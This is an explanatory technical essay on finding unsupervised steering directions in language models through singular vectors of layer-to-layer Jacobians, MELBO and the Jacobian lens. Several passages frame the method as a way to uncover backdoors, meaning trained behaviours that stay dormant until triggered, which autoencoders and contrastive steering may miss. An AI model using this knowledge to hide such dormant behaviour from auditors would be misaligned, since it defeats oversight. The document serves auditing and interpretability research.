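# Singular vectors of layer-to-layer Jacobians as unsupervised steering directions

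## Steering vectors, derivatives and the question being asked

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while the model runs, to change what it writes. Most steering vectors start from a behaviour chosen in advance, such as refusing a request or writing cheerfully, but some researchers try to find them without choosing a behaviour first. They push the model's state at an early layer in different directions, measure how far the state at a later layer moves, and keep the directions that move it most. For very small pushes, these directions are the top singular vectors of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that links the two layers. It is harder to establish whether they correspond to anything meaningful, partly because "meaningful" can mean several things.

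### The residual stream

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector begins as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

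Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token's stream separately. An MLP layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get the inputs to its neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. It passes each input through a nonlinear function, then multiplies the results by a second matrix and writes the output back to the stream. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

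If every layer only multiplied by fixed matrices, the product of those matrices would describe a whole stack of layers, but nonlinear functions prevent this. Swish, which the Qwen 3 models use, multiplies a neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the input. Its slope is close to 1 for large positive inputs, one half at zero, and close to 0 for large negative inputs. The same small change to a neuron's input can therefore change its output by almost as much on one prompt and hardly at all on another. Attention is also nonlinear, because the weights that determine where information moves depend on the stream too. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis and called their lack of progress on these layers a major weakness.

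Golden (2025) offers a partial workaround in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. Golden freezes the nonlinear parts of the model (the neuron gates, attention weights and normalisation factors) at the values they take on one input. The remaining computation is linear, and the resulting matrices reproduce the model's output on that input with a relative error of about one in a million. However, every new prompt needs new matrices. Ordinary derivatives are also better for predicting the effect of a small push, because they include how the push shifts the gates, while frozen gates cannot respond to it.

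### Steering towards a behaviour somebody has named

The term "steering vector" dates from 2022. Subramani (2026) recounts in *Harnessing the Latent Space* that it first meant a vector that makes a frozen model, in that case the small GPT-2, reproduce one chosen sentence exactly. The same project then averaged the vectors for positive and negative Yelp reviews separately and added multiples of the difference. "The desserts were very bland" did not change at multiples of 0.5 and 1, but became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. In the opposite direction, the strongest push turned "the taste is excellent!" into "taste is bitter taste is bitter", which reversed the sentiment but broke the grammar.

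Current practice applies the same subtraction to the model's activations, the values inside it as it runs. A researcher collects N prompts, each with one response that shows the behaviour and one that does not. In the common multiple-choice version, the responses are simply "(A)" and "(B)". The researcher runs the model on both, records the activations a⁺ and a⁻ at a chosen layer, at the position of the answer letter, and averages the differences. In the notation of *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026):

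v = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

The recipe takes little compute but is unreliable for some behaviours, a problem that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines. A more basic limit for an auditor is that someone must already know the behaviour well enough to write contrasting examples.

Mack and Turner (2024) point out in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* that when a model fails at a dangerous task, an evaluator cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or was given the wrong prompt. Backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only when a trigger is present, are a worse problem because most defences assume that the defender already knows what the bad behaviour is. Mack and Turner wanted changes to a model's internals that bring out behaviours nobody specified, so that people could inspect them afterwards.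 They called this problem mechanistically eliciting latent behaviours (MELBO). An internal change has an advantage over a lucky prompt because the auditor can apply the same vector to many other prompts and see whether the behaviour returns.

Sparse autoencoders also need no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. It is trained to reconstruct the activations in its training data accurately, and learning a feature that is never active there does not improve that reconstruction. A backdoor whose trigger is missing from the data could be such a feature. A search for directions with large downstream effects does not depend on which features the data activates, and it can run on a handful of prompts, while an autoencoder needs a large dataset.

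The contrast is not entirely clean. Mack and Turner concede that a model might track whether its input is unusual even on ordinary text, in which case an autoencoder could pick up the relevant feature. A feature can also be active without causing the behaviour under investigation. OpenAI notes, in a post comparing two related models through their autoencoder features, that this can be true even of the features whose activity differs most. The two kinds of direction overlap somewhat. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports mixed success at breaking MELBO vectors down into autoencoder features.

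### From a push to a table of sensitivities

To search for effects one needs a definition of effect. Pick an early layer s, the source layer, and a later layer t, the target layer. Add a vector θ to the residual stream at layer s, at every token position, and let the model run on to layer t. Subtract the activations that the same prompt gives without the push, and average over positions and prompts. The rule that turns θ into this average change is the slice map:

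Δ(θ) = average of [ activations at t with θ added at s − activations at t without it ]

The length of θ is the steering norm R. Adding a zero vector changes nothing, so Δ(0) = 0. Layers only add to the residual stream, so θ carries through to layer t. If steering didn't change the outputs of the layers in between, Δ(θ) would equal θ. Any difference between Δ(θ) and θ therefore comes from changes in those outputs.

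Mack and Turner illustrate the idea with layer 6 as the source and layer 10 as the target. They measure the change at an intermediate layer rather than in the model's output because they guess that early layers compute meaningful features, middle layers turn these into something like a plan, and the last layers select particular tokens. If so, a large change in the middle layers would be a change in that plan.

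For a small enough push, the slice map is close to linear, so Δ(θ) ≈ Jθ, where J is the Jacobian at θ = 0. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative ∂Δᵢ/∂θⱼ, the rate at which the i-th number at the target layer changes as the j-th number at the source layer increases. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the same first-order approximation to describe how a push at one token affects the final layer at that token and every later one.

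A real Jacobian is large. The residual stream of Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 dimensions, which makes more than nine million entries. Two dimensions are enough to see how it works:

| | per unit of push on source number 1 | per unit of push on source number 2 |
|---|---|---|
| change in target number 1 | 3 | 0 |
| change in target number 2 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose that pushing the first source coordinate by one unit changes the target by (3, 4), and pushing the second by one unit changes it by (0, 5). Both changes have length 5, so the two coordinates look equally important when tested separately. A push of the same length spread over both, (0.71, 0.71), changes the target by (2.12, 6.36), which has length 6.71. If the two parts have opposite signs, (0.71, −0.71), their effects partly cancel, and the target changes by (2.12, −0.71), which has length 2.24.

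No push of length 1 has a larger effect than the first of these diagonal pushes or a smaller effect than the second. The singular value decomposition, J = UΣVᵀ, finds such directions for any matrix. The columns of V are the right singular vectors, here (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). They are input directions at right angles to one another, ordered from most to least amplified by J. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, 6.71 and 2.24, which are the amounts of amplification. The columns of U, the left singular vectors, are the output directions that these inputs map to, here (0.32, 0.95) and (0.95, −0.32), which are also at right angles. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes the right singular vectors as what the model reads and the left singular vectors as what the Jacobian writes.

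The top right singular vector is the direction in which a tiny push of a given length moves the target layer most. Finding it requires no specified behaviour, label or contrasting pair. However, tiny pushes rarely change what a model writes, and because the slice map is nonlinear, the Jacobian describes it less accurately as θ grows. Two later methods therefore go beyond the Jacobian. The MELBO objective searches with pushes of a fixed, finite length, and deep causal transcoders fit a small network to the slice map.

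### The bet on large effects

All of these methods assume that a direction with an unusually large downstream effect for its length is one the model uses. Mack and Turner put this as "High-impact features are structurally important". As evidence, they report that random vectors of the same length as their most interesting learned ones typically produced a rewording of the model's normal answer, or no change at all. This is what one would expect if only certain directions matter, because a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions has almost no overlap with any particular direction. By their own account, the finding is a subjective impression from experiments rather than a measured rate.

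Later work gives a possible reason for the robustness. According to *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), natural activations sit in separate basins. The paper's hypothesis is that successive layers pull a perturbed activation back into a basin, and that steering works by moving it into a different one. If so, a perturbation that persists through ten layers has avoided much of this correction, so its persistence is informative.

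But the size of a direction's effect is weak evidence when the search selected for size. Every matrix has a largest singular value, even a matrix of random numbers. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) tests a candidate direction against 100 random directions of the same length, which is a sensible control for a direction found some other way. For small pushes, though, the top singular vector beats random directions by construction, so we learn little from that comparison.

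Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found the same problem in a related method. Interpretability researchers often copy part of a model's state from one run into another and treat a larger change in the output as stronger evidence that they have found the right part. But parts chosen by training often change the output more than copying the entire state does, by a median factor of two to three on one benchmark. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to first order, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remainder has an opposing effect, and training for a large effect favours such parts. When they changed only the training objective, so that it targeted the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. Their experiments concern copied states rather than added vectors, but the case for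 a high-impact steering direction likewise has to rest on evidence other than its impact.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Papers on steering conflate whether a direction changes activations, whether it changes behaviour coherently, and whether that behaviour exists in the model without steering. A positive answer to one of these questions does not imply a positive answer to the next.

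The slice map measures only how a direction changes activations at the target layer. A direction can score highly by turning those activations into noise, or by changing them in a way that later layers do not use.

Judging coherence requires reading the text. Mack and Turner initially worried that small pushes would do nothing and large ones would produce gibberish, but for most of the examples they tried, an intermediate length gave varied but fluent text. The range of usable lengths is limited, as the bitter restaurant review showed, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes the decline at high strength to activations leaving the region where training normally puts them. Direction matters as well as strength. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moved a model's state from one weekday to another, for instance from Tuesday to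 Friday, in 50 steps. Outputs stayed close to those the model produces by itself when the steps followed the curve on which natural activations lie, but strayed far from them when the steps followed a straight line, as they do when a steering vector is added.

Even when steered text is fluent and consistent, the push may have created the behaviour rather than uncovered it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) give an example of each possibility in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. They trained models of about seven billion parameters to write down a running state after each of a series of moves, then edited the internal value of one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, against about 2% for random edits of the same rank, so the edit was acting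 on something the model uses. They then applied standard steering vectors to two ordinary tasks, changing verbs to the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. The vectors achieved 54% and 82% of the effect of a reference intervention, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the change in activations that normally separates the two conditions. At natural length they did very little. Copying in the model's own activation at that layer achieved less than 2% of the reference effect.

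*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes one way this can happen, in which an intervention produces the expected output by activating a dormant pathway that the model has but does not use on ordinary inputs. Other researchers dispute that interpretation of the evidence. An auditor may not want to rule out such pathways, because a backdoor is also dormant on ordinary inputs, and requiring every intervention to stay close to familiar activations would hide it. The auditor needs to know whether some real input could activate the pathway, and a steering vector alone does not provide that input.

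## Computing the singular vectors of a Jacobian across several layers

The most direct way to find high-impact directions is to compute the Jacobian of the slice map and take its right singular vectors. Researchers developed this method on image generators, where a direction's effect is easy to see, and later applied it to language models. The language-model version is called a linear deep causal transcoder (linear DCT). If the transcoder's small network has no nonlinearity, fitting it to the slice map amounts to computing these singular vectors.

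### From prompts to steering vectors

1. Choose some prompts, a source layer s and a target layer t. Experiments on 32-layer models have used between one and sixteen prompts, with layer 10 as the source and layer 20 as the target.
2. Set up the slice map Δ(θ) for these layers, averaging over token positions and over the chosen prompts.
3. Differentiate Δ at θ = 0 to get the Jacobian J.
4. Decompose it as J = U diag(α) Vᵀ, where α lists the singular values from largest to smallest.
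5. Take a column of V, multiply it by the steering norm R or by −R, and add the result at layer s, at every position, while the model writes a reply.
6. Read the reply, then repeat step 5 on prompts that played no part in computing J.

Steering starts only at step 5. Before that, the model runs on its ordinary activations, because the derivative is evaluated at θ = 0. The unsteered activations that Δ subtracts do not depend on θ, so they contribute nothing to the derivative.

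The ten-layer gap is a compromise. A longer gap filters out more of the pushes whose effects fade, but every extra layer adds computation, and a very late layer may have erased the relevant direction or reused it for something else.

Researchers cannot use the Jacobian alone to choose R, the length of the steering vector, because doubling R doubles the predicted effect of every direction and leaves their ranking unchanged.

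Because θ enters at every position, the activations at each token respond to the push at that token and at all earlier ones, and J sums these effects. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses the same fact to test how well an averaged Jacobian predicts steering. Each of its vectors promotes a chosen word and is not a singular vector. In 18 of 19 language models, adding the vector halfway through the network made the chosen word the top candidate for at least 92% of the words tried. The Jacobian's predictions of how the probabilities of all the other words would shift had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured shifts over the 19 models. With the words shuffled, the correlation was at most 0.04. First derivatives can therefore be informative, though far from exact, even for pushes large enough to change the output.

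### Why the top right singular vector has the largest effect

Let v be any vector of length 1 at the source layer. The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are at right angles and span the whole space, so v is a combination of them:

v = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, with c₁² + c₂² + … = 1

J maps each vᵢ to αᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is the matching column of U. Therefore

Jv = c₁α₁u₁ + c₂α₂u₂ + …

The uᵢ also have length 1 and are at right angles, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

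‖Jv‖² = c₁²α₁² + c₂²α₂² + …

For a unit vector v, ‖Jv‖² is a weighted average of the squared singular values, so it cannot exceed the largest, α₁². Hence ‖Jv‖ ≤ α₁, with equality when v = v₁. For unit vectors orthogonal to v₁, the weight c₁ on α₁² is zero, so by the same argument v₂ maximizes ‖Jv‖ among them, and so on for the remaining singular vectors.

In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, the squared singular values are 45 and 5. A unit push on the first source coordinate alone is an equal mixture of the two singular vectors, so the squared length of the output is the average of 45 and 5, which is 25. This matches the length of 5 found by direct multiplication.

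Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018), in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, reach the same result by writing ‖Jv‖² as vᵀJᵀJv. The best v is then the top eigenvector of JᵀJ, the direction that JᵀJ stretches most without turning it. Several of the faster algorithms therefore work with JᵀJ.

A linear DCT predicts the change at the target layer as

α₁(v₁·θ)u₁ + α₂(v₂·θ)u₂ + …

Each term is a factor, which pairs an input direction with the output direction it drives. Fitting the network means choosing factors that minimize the sum of squared differences between the entries of U diag(α) Vᵀ and those of J. If the input directions must be orthogonal to one another, and the output directions too, the solution is the singular value decomposition. When the singular values all differ, the solution is unique except for signs. Without the orthogonality requirement, many other sets of factors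 fit J equally well. The requirement also limits the number of factors to the dimension of the residual stream.

The published algorithm for linear DCTs swaps the labels of the singular vectors, assigning the left ones to the inputs and the right ones to the outputs. With J arranged as here, one row per target coordinate, the input directions are the right singular vectors. Someone who followed the published wording would add output directions at the source layer, and the code would run without an error because both kinds of vector have the same number of entries.

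The decomposition also does not determine the sign of each direction. Replacing u and v with −u and −v leaves uvᵀ unchanged, so software may return either v or −v. Steering with v and −v has equal and opposite effects to first order. For steering vectors of finite length, the nonlinear layers break this symmetry, and one sign may bring out a behaviour that the other does not. Experimenters therefore try both, for example by turning 256 singular vectors into 512 steering vectors.

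### Averaging or stacking the prompts

With n prompts there are n Jacobians, J₁ to Jₙ. A linear DCT averages them and decomposes the result. The alternative is to stack them into one tall matrix, whose right singular vectors are the top eigenvectors of the sum

J₁ᵀJ₁ + J₂ᵀJ₂ + … + JₙᵀJₙ

Averaging scores a direction by the length of its mean change, while stacking scores it by the mean squared length of its changes. The two scores differ by the variance:

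mean of ‖Jₚv‖² = ‖mean of Jₚv‖² + mean of ‖Jₚv − mean‖²

A direction that moves the target by (3, 0) on each of two prompts scores 9 under both averaging and stacking. A direction that moves it by (5, 0) on the first prompt and (−5, 0) on the second scores 0 under averaging, because its changes cancel, and 25 under stacking.

Averaging the Jacobians over prompts favours directions that have the same effect on every prompt. Stacking them also favours directions whose effect depends on the prompt, including those that have a large effect on one prompt and none on the rest. From the algebra, one would expect stacking to find a more varied set and averaging to find directions that carry over better to new prompts, though this is not a measured result. A weakness of stacking is that one unusually sensitive prompt can dominate the sum.

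The 2024 MELBO objective averages the squared lengths of the changes across prompts, so for small pushes it is a form of stacking the prompts' Jacobians. Token positions can also be stacked or averaged, and Δ averages over them, so opposite changes at different tokens cancel.

In *JLD*, Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026) study which changes to an early feature vector most affect the final output of DINOv2-S, a network that turns images into features. They average JᵀJ over images and over positions within each image, perturbing one image patch at a time, and keep the top 64 of 384 eigenvectors, which account for 76.5% of the total sensitivity. They then measure how far a distortion moves the early features along only these 64 directions. This measure has a correlation of 0.850 with human ratings of how bad the distortion looks, compared with 0.784 when all 384 directions count equally. They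 computed the directions without human ratings, so in this network at least, the most sensitive directions reflect something that also matters to people.

### What the computation costs

Software for training neural networks can multiply by a Jacobian J without building it. A forward-mode pass takes an input direction v and returns Jv, and a backward pass takes an output direction w and returns Jᵀw. Setting w to the unit vector for one output coordinate gives one row of J, so a model with a residual stream 4,096 wide needs 4,096 backward passes for the full matrix. It would also take 4,096 forward-mode passes, which give one column each. The full matrix has about 17 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes at four bytes each, which is small enough to store easily.

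Because Δ is an average, each backward pass covers the whole batch of prompts. Stacking takes no more passes than averaging if each prompt has its own copy of θ, because the prompts do not affect one another.

A cheaper variant uses a random projection. One draws a random matrix W with 32 rows and 4,096 columns, and differentiates WΔ(θ) instead of Δ(θ). The result is WJ, which has 32 rows and needs only 32 backward passes. If w is a row of W, the corresponding row of WJ is

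α₁(w·u₁)v₁ + α₂(w·u₂)v₂ + …

Each row of WJ is a random mixture of the right singular vectors of J, in which vectors with larger singular values tend to get more weight. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, the top right singular vectors of WJ lie close to those of J. If the singular values are all similar, the mixtures favour no direction, and the vectors found are hardly better than a random set. One more forward-mode pass for each vector v found this way gives Jv, and rescaling Jv to length 1 gives the output direction.

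The variant returns at most 32 directions, but its best vector outperformed the exact Jacobian's best in tests on refusal. This is odd for an approximation and suggests that the exact singular vectors are not quite the right target.

Power iteration converges to v₁, the top right singular vector. It starts from a random v, computes Jv with a forward-mode pass and JᵀJv with a backward pass, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the coefficient of vᵢ by αᵢ² before rescaling, so the component along v₁ outgrows the others. In the two-dimensional example, if v starts at (1, 0), its components along v₁ and v₂ are equally large. The v₂ component is 1/9 as large as the v₁ component after one round and 1/81 as large after two. At that point v is (0.72, 0.70), close to the correct (0.71, 0.71).

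*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) computes several vectors at once by running the iteration on a set of vectors and making them orthogonal again after every round. Otherwise they would all converge towards v₁. For software without forward-mode differentiation, Ramesh and colleagues build the forward-mode product from two backward passes.

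Power iteration takes less computation than the full Jacobian only when you need a few directions. Ten rounds take 100 passes of each kind for 10 vectors, but 5,120 of each for 512 vectors, which is more work than computing the full Jacobian. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) reports that finding 3 vectors for an image model took about 10 seconds, and finding 50 took three to four minutes, on a single consumer graphics card.

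Convergence is slow when singular values are close together. With values of 3.0 and 2.9, reducing the unwanted component a hundredfold takes 68 rounds.

### When the directions are stable

Singular values that are close together make the singular vectors unreliable, which is a more serious problem than slow convergence. The researcher wants to learn about a matrix J but decomposes J + E, where the error E can come from two sources. The first is the choice of prompts, since a Jacobian computed on eight prompts differs from one computed on eight others. The second is that, even with unlimited prompts, the slice map may consist of some clean factors plus a remainder that no small set of factors describes.

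Wedin's theorem, from 1972, says how far the error E can turn the singular vectors. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) restates it in a simple form. For the subspace spanned by the top r singular vectors, on either the input or the output side,

sin(largest angle between true and noisy subspace) ≤ ‖E‖ / gap

Here ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E, and the gap is the smallest difference between one of the top r singular values of J and one of the remaining singular values of J + E. The version in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) applies only if ‖E‖ is smaller than the difference between the r-th and (r+1)-th singular values of J.

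In the two-dimensional example, the singular values are 6.71 and 2.24. An error with ‖E‖ = 0.4 can move the second value by at most 0.4, which leaves a gap of at least 4.07. The sine of the angle between the original and perturbed top directions is then at most 0.4/4.07 ≈ 0.098, so the top direction turns by less than 6 degrees.

Now take a diagonal matrix with entries 3.0 and 2.9, whose singular vectors are the coordinate axes:

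| | J | E | J + E |
|---|---|---|---|
| first row | 3.0, 0 | −0.05, 0.05 | 2.95, 0.05 |
| second row | 0, 2.9 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 2.95 |

The error E has a norm of only 0.07, but it turns the singular vectors by 45 degrees, so those of J + E are the two diagonals. The singular values are still 3.0 and 2.9. If all other singular values were far smaller, the plane containing the two vectors would barely move. When several singular values are similar, it therefore makes sense to trust the subspace spanned by their vectors and not to read much into any single vector.

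Wedin's theorem does not assume that the errors are random, which suits this setting because neither the choice of prompts nor the leftover part of the slice map resembles independent noise. This generality makes the bound conservative. When the noise is random, it can be loose or even vacuous, as *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) points out before deriving tighter bounds. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) gives separate bounds for the left and right singular subspaces and for individual singular vectors. These fit steering better, since only the right singular vectors go back into the model.

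A researcher can test whether the directions are stable by repeating the computation on fresh data and comparing the results, though stable directions can still be meaningless. Saini and colleagues did this with new image crops and new random probes, and the two 64-dimensional subspaces had an overlap of 0.962, where 1 would be a perfect match. Directions from a single image had a median overlap of 0.72 with the standard set. Two different methods applied to the same image agreed only to 0.69, so much of the mismatch may come from estimation error rather than real differences between images.

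### Image generators

Ramesh and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers, the latent vector, into an image. They computed the Jacobian of the image with respect to the latent vector and moved the latent vector along the Jacobian's leading right singular vectors, which they found without using labels. For one generated face, the first two changed hair length and the direction the face pointed, the third shortened the fringe, the next two changed the background colour, and the sixth and seventh changed the hair colour.

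However, vectors of the same rank changed different attributes in different faces. The top vector changed the viewing angle of one face, the gender of a second, the hair length of a third and the hair colour of a fourth. To follow one direction over a longer distance, Ramesh and colleagues recomputed the singular vectors after every small step, flipping the sign where necessary so that the path did not double back. The resulting paths are curved, unlike the straight path along a steering vector.

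They then trained new GANs with a penalty that aligned the top right singular vectors with the coordinates of the latent vector, so that each coordinate would do the same thing for every image. Their most successful version aligned 32 vectors. This is the source of the claim, repeated in work on language models, that the method finds about 32 interpretable directions in GANs. The paper describes 19 of that model's coordinates, some of which overlap (three change hair colour and style, and two open the mouth). The training also encouraged these directions, so they are weak evidence about networks trained in the ordinary way, and the seven changes to the single face are more relevant. *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2021) continued the training approach with a penalty that pushes different latent coordinates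 to change the image in directions at right angles to each other.

Park and colleagues applied the method to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise over many steps. They took the Jacobian from the noisy image to the narrowest layer inside the network. This brought the method closer to its use in language models because the target was an internal state, like a target layer in a transformer, rather than the finished image. Directions from the first steps changed coarse properties such as age or species, while those from later steps changed details such as facial expression.

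Their comparison with random directions is more informative than one based on effect size. Pushing along a random direction badly distorted the picture, but when they first projected that direction onto the space spanned by the singular vectors, it produced a clean edit, such as a change of pose. The space as a whole therefore seems to matter more than the particular singular vectors. However, the evidence consists of example pictures that the researchers labelled by eye. There were also failures, such as a direction that added a beard but also turned a woman into a man, presumably because the training data contained few bearded women.

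The text prompt strongly influenced the directions Park and colleagues found. With the prompt "lion", all the top directions had to do with lions. Directions from one image worked on others at the first step of generation but not reliably at later steps. Haas and colleagues had more success with transfer, using the Jacobian from the narrowest layer to the network's prediction. They found directions that made small local edits, such as closing the eyes or raising the eyebrows, and these had similar effects on other faces.

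Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, use the leading right singular vector for a practical purpose, to stop diffusion models from copying their training images. They found that one singular value grows much larger than the others partway through generation, especially when the model is about to reproduce a training image. At each step they split the model's update δ into the part along the leading right singular vector v₁ and the rest, and reverse the first part:

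δ′ = δ − 2(v₁·δ)v₁

The new update has the same length as the old one. The sign ambiguity does no harm, because v₁ appears twice in the formula.

In models trained on 4,096 photographs of faces, this reduced the share of copied images late in training from 51.6% to 7.6%. In a related type of generator, the share fell from 60.2% to 8.0%. Random projections with 64 rows kept much of the benefit, with overall copying rates of 10.0% and 14.0%. The outcome is measured as distance to the training images, so it does not depend on anyone's impression of what a direction means. But the result concerns a single, known problem, and the researchers knew in advance what to measure.

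In a language model, the output directions are lists of activations, which can't be inspected by eye like an image of a face. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) translates singular vectors into vocabulary words, using a Jacobian with the model's gates frozen, as in Golden's work. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words for the top three vectors in Qwen 3 8B include "highway" and "exit". These words fit the sentence, but they describe what the model was already doing with that one prompt. A search for latent behaviours needs directions that bring out something the prompt alone does not.

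## Averaging the Jacobian over many contexts: the Jacobian lens

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general use of a direction with whatever the model is doing in that prompt. Averaging over many unrelated prompts keeps the general part and cancels much of the rest. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used this idea to build the Jacobian lens, presented in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly to read concepts that a model represents but does not write. The lens also gives a steering vector for every token in the vocabulary, so its directions are labeled, unlike singular vectors.

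Let h(ℓ, p) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position p, and let L be the final layer. A push at position p can change the final layer at p and at every later position q. The lens averages all of these effects:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, positions p and positions q ≥ p of ∂h(L, q) / ∂h(ℓ, p)

The Anthropic researchers averaged the Jacobian across 1,000 prompts similar to pretraining text. This gives one square matrix per layer, which they can apply to any prompt without recomputing it. The linear DCT also averages over prompts and positions, but it uses a handful of prompts and stops at an intermediate layer.

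The final layer is a convenient target because the model already has a matrix for converting its state into token scores. This unembedding matrix, W_U, has one row per token. Multiplying it by the normalised final state gives each token's score, or logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. To read an activation h at layer ℓ, the researchers compute J_ℓh, normalise it, multiply by W_U and list the tokens with the highest scores. On average over contexts, the activation makes the model more likely to write these tokens, now or later in the text.

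For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens readout at the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to h, which is equivalent to setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens agree closely in the last several layers but diverge in earlier ones, where the Anthropic researchers found the Jacobian lens more reliable. The tuned lens also uses one linear map per layer, but it fits the map to the model's predictions. On prompts with an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to produce the final answer instead of the intermediate step.

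### A steering vector for every word

The rows of W_UJ_ℓ are the lens vectors at layer ℓ, one for each token. Each points in the direction that most increases its token's score on average. The proof is short if we set aside the final normalisation.

That normalisation divides the final state by its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. In some models it also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Everything except the division is linear, so *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* absorbs it into the rows of W_U. Call the adjusted row for word w its readout vector, r_w. Then

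logit of w = (r_w · h) / size(h) + constant

and the lens vector for w is j_w = J_ℓᵀ r_w.

Now add the same small vector δ at every position of layer ℓ. To first order, the final state at position q changes by the sum of the effects from q and all earlier positions. Take the dot product of this change with r_w, add up over all positions q, and average over prompts of equal length. Since δ is the same everywhere, it comes out of the sums:

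average total change in r_w · h = C (j_w · δ)

Here C is the number of pairs of positions. The paper adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. If every pair counts equally, this changes only C. For a δ of fixed length, the dot product j_w · δ is largest when δ points in the same direction as j_w.

The result holds even if different prompts have very different Jacobians, because an average of linear functions is linear. On any one prompt, however, another direction may raise the word's score faster.

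The proof's weak point is the division by size. The paper holds the size fixed, but it varies between positions and changes as the push grows, so the proof strictly concerns r_w · h rather than the logit. Raising a word's logit also does not guarantee that the model will write the word, because the same push may raise other logits more.

### Labelled words and unlabelled singular vectors

Lens vectors and singular vectors come from the same kind of matrix, but a lens vector maximises the effect on one chosen word, while the top right singular vector maximises the length of the whole change, regardless of what the change means.

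The earlier two-dimensional example shows how a lens vector can differ from the top right singular vector. Its Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Suppose the target is the final layer and some word has the readout vector (1, 0), so only the first target coordinate affects the word's score. The word's lens vector is then (3, 0), which points along the first source coordinate. A push of length 1 in that direction changes the target by (3, 4) and raises the word's score by 3. A push of the same length along the top right singular vector, (0.71, 0.71), changes the target by (2.12, 6.36). This change is larger, with length 6.71 rather than 5, but it raises the word's score by only 2.12.

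*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* gives the exact relation between the two sets of vectors. With singular values αᵢ, left singular vectors uᵢ and right singular vectors vᵢ,

j_w = α₁(u₁ · r_w)v₁ + α₂(u₂ · r_w)v₂ + …

Every lens vector is therefore a mixture of right singular vectors. A singular vector contributes more if J_ℓ amplifies it more and if its output direction matches the word's readout vector more closely. In the example, the first singular value is three times the second, but the word's readout vector overlaps three times as much with the second output direction as with the first, so the two singular vectors contribute equally.

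Singular vectors are orthogonal, and there are at most as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions. Lens vectors are more numerous, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, and they overlap. In the middle layers they span most of the stream, so knowing that an activation lies in their span is not very informative. The Anthropic researchers instead define the J-space as the set of non-negative weighted sums of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25. At each layer they find the J-space point closest to an activation. These points account for less than 10% of the variance of the activations, after correcting for the variance that the same number of random vectors would explain.

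Singular vectors also depend on how length is measured, so their ranking by amplification would be partly arbitrary if individual coordinates of the residual stream could be stretched without changing the model's outputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* proves that RMSNorm, the normalisation used in Llama 3 models, prevents this. Without normalisation, one could double a coordinate and halve every weight that multiplies it. The outputs would stay the same, but a push of length 1 along that coordinate would have half its former effect, and the singular vectors would change. With RMSNorm, each layer divides the stream by its overall length before applying its weights, so the only linear changes of coordinates that those weights can undo are rotations, reflections and uniform rescalings. These changes express the same singular vectors in new coordinates and leave their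 order unchanged.

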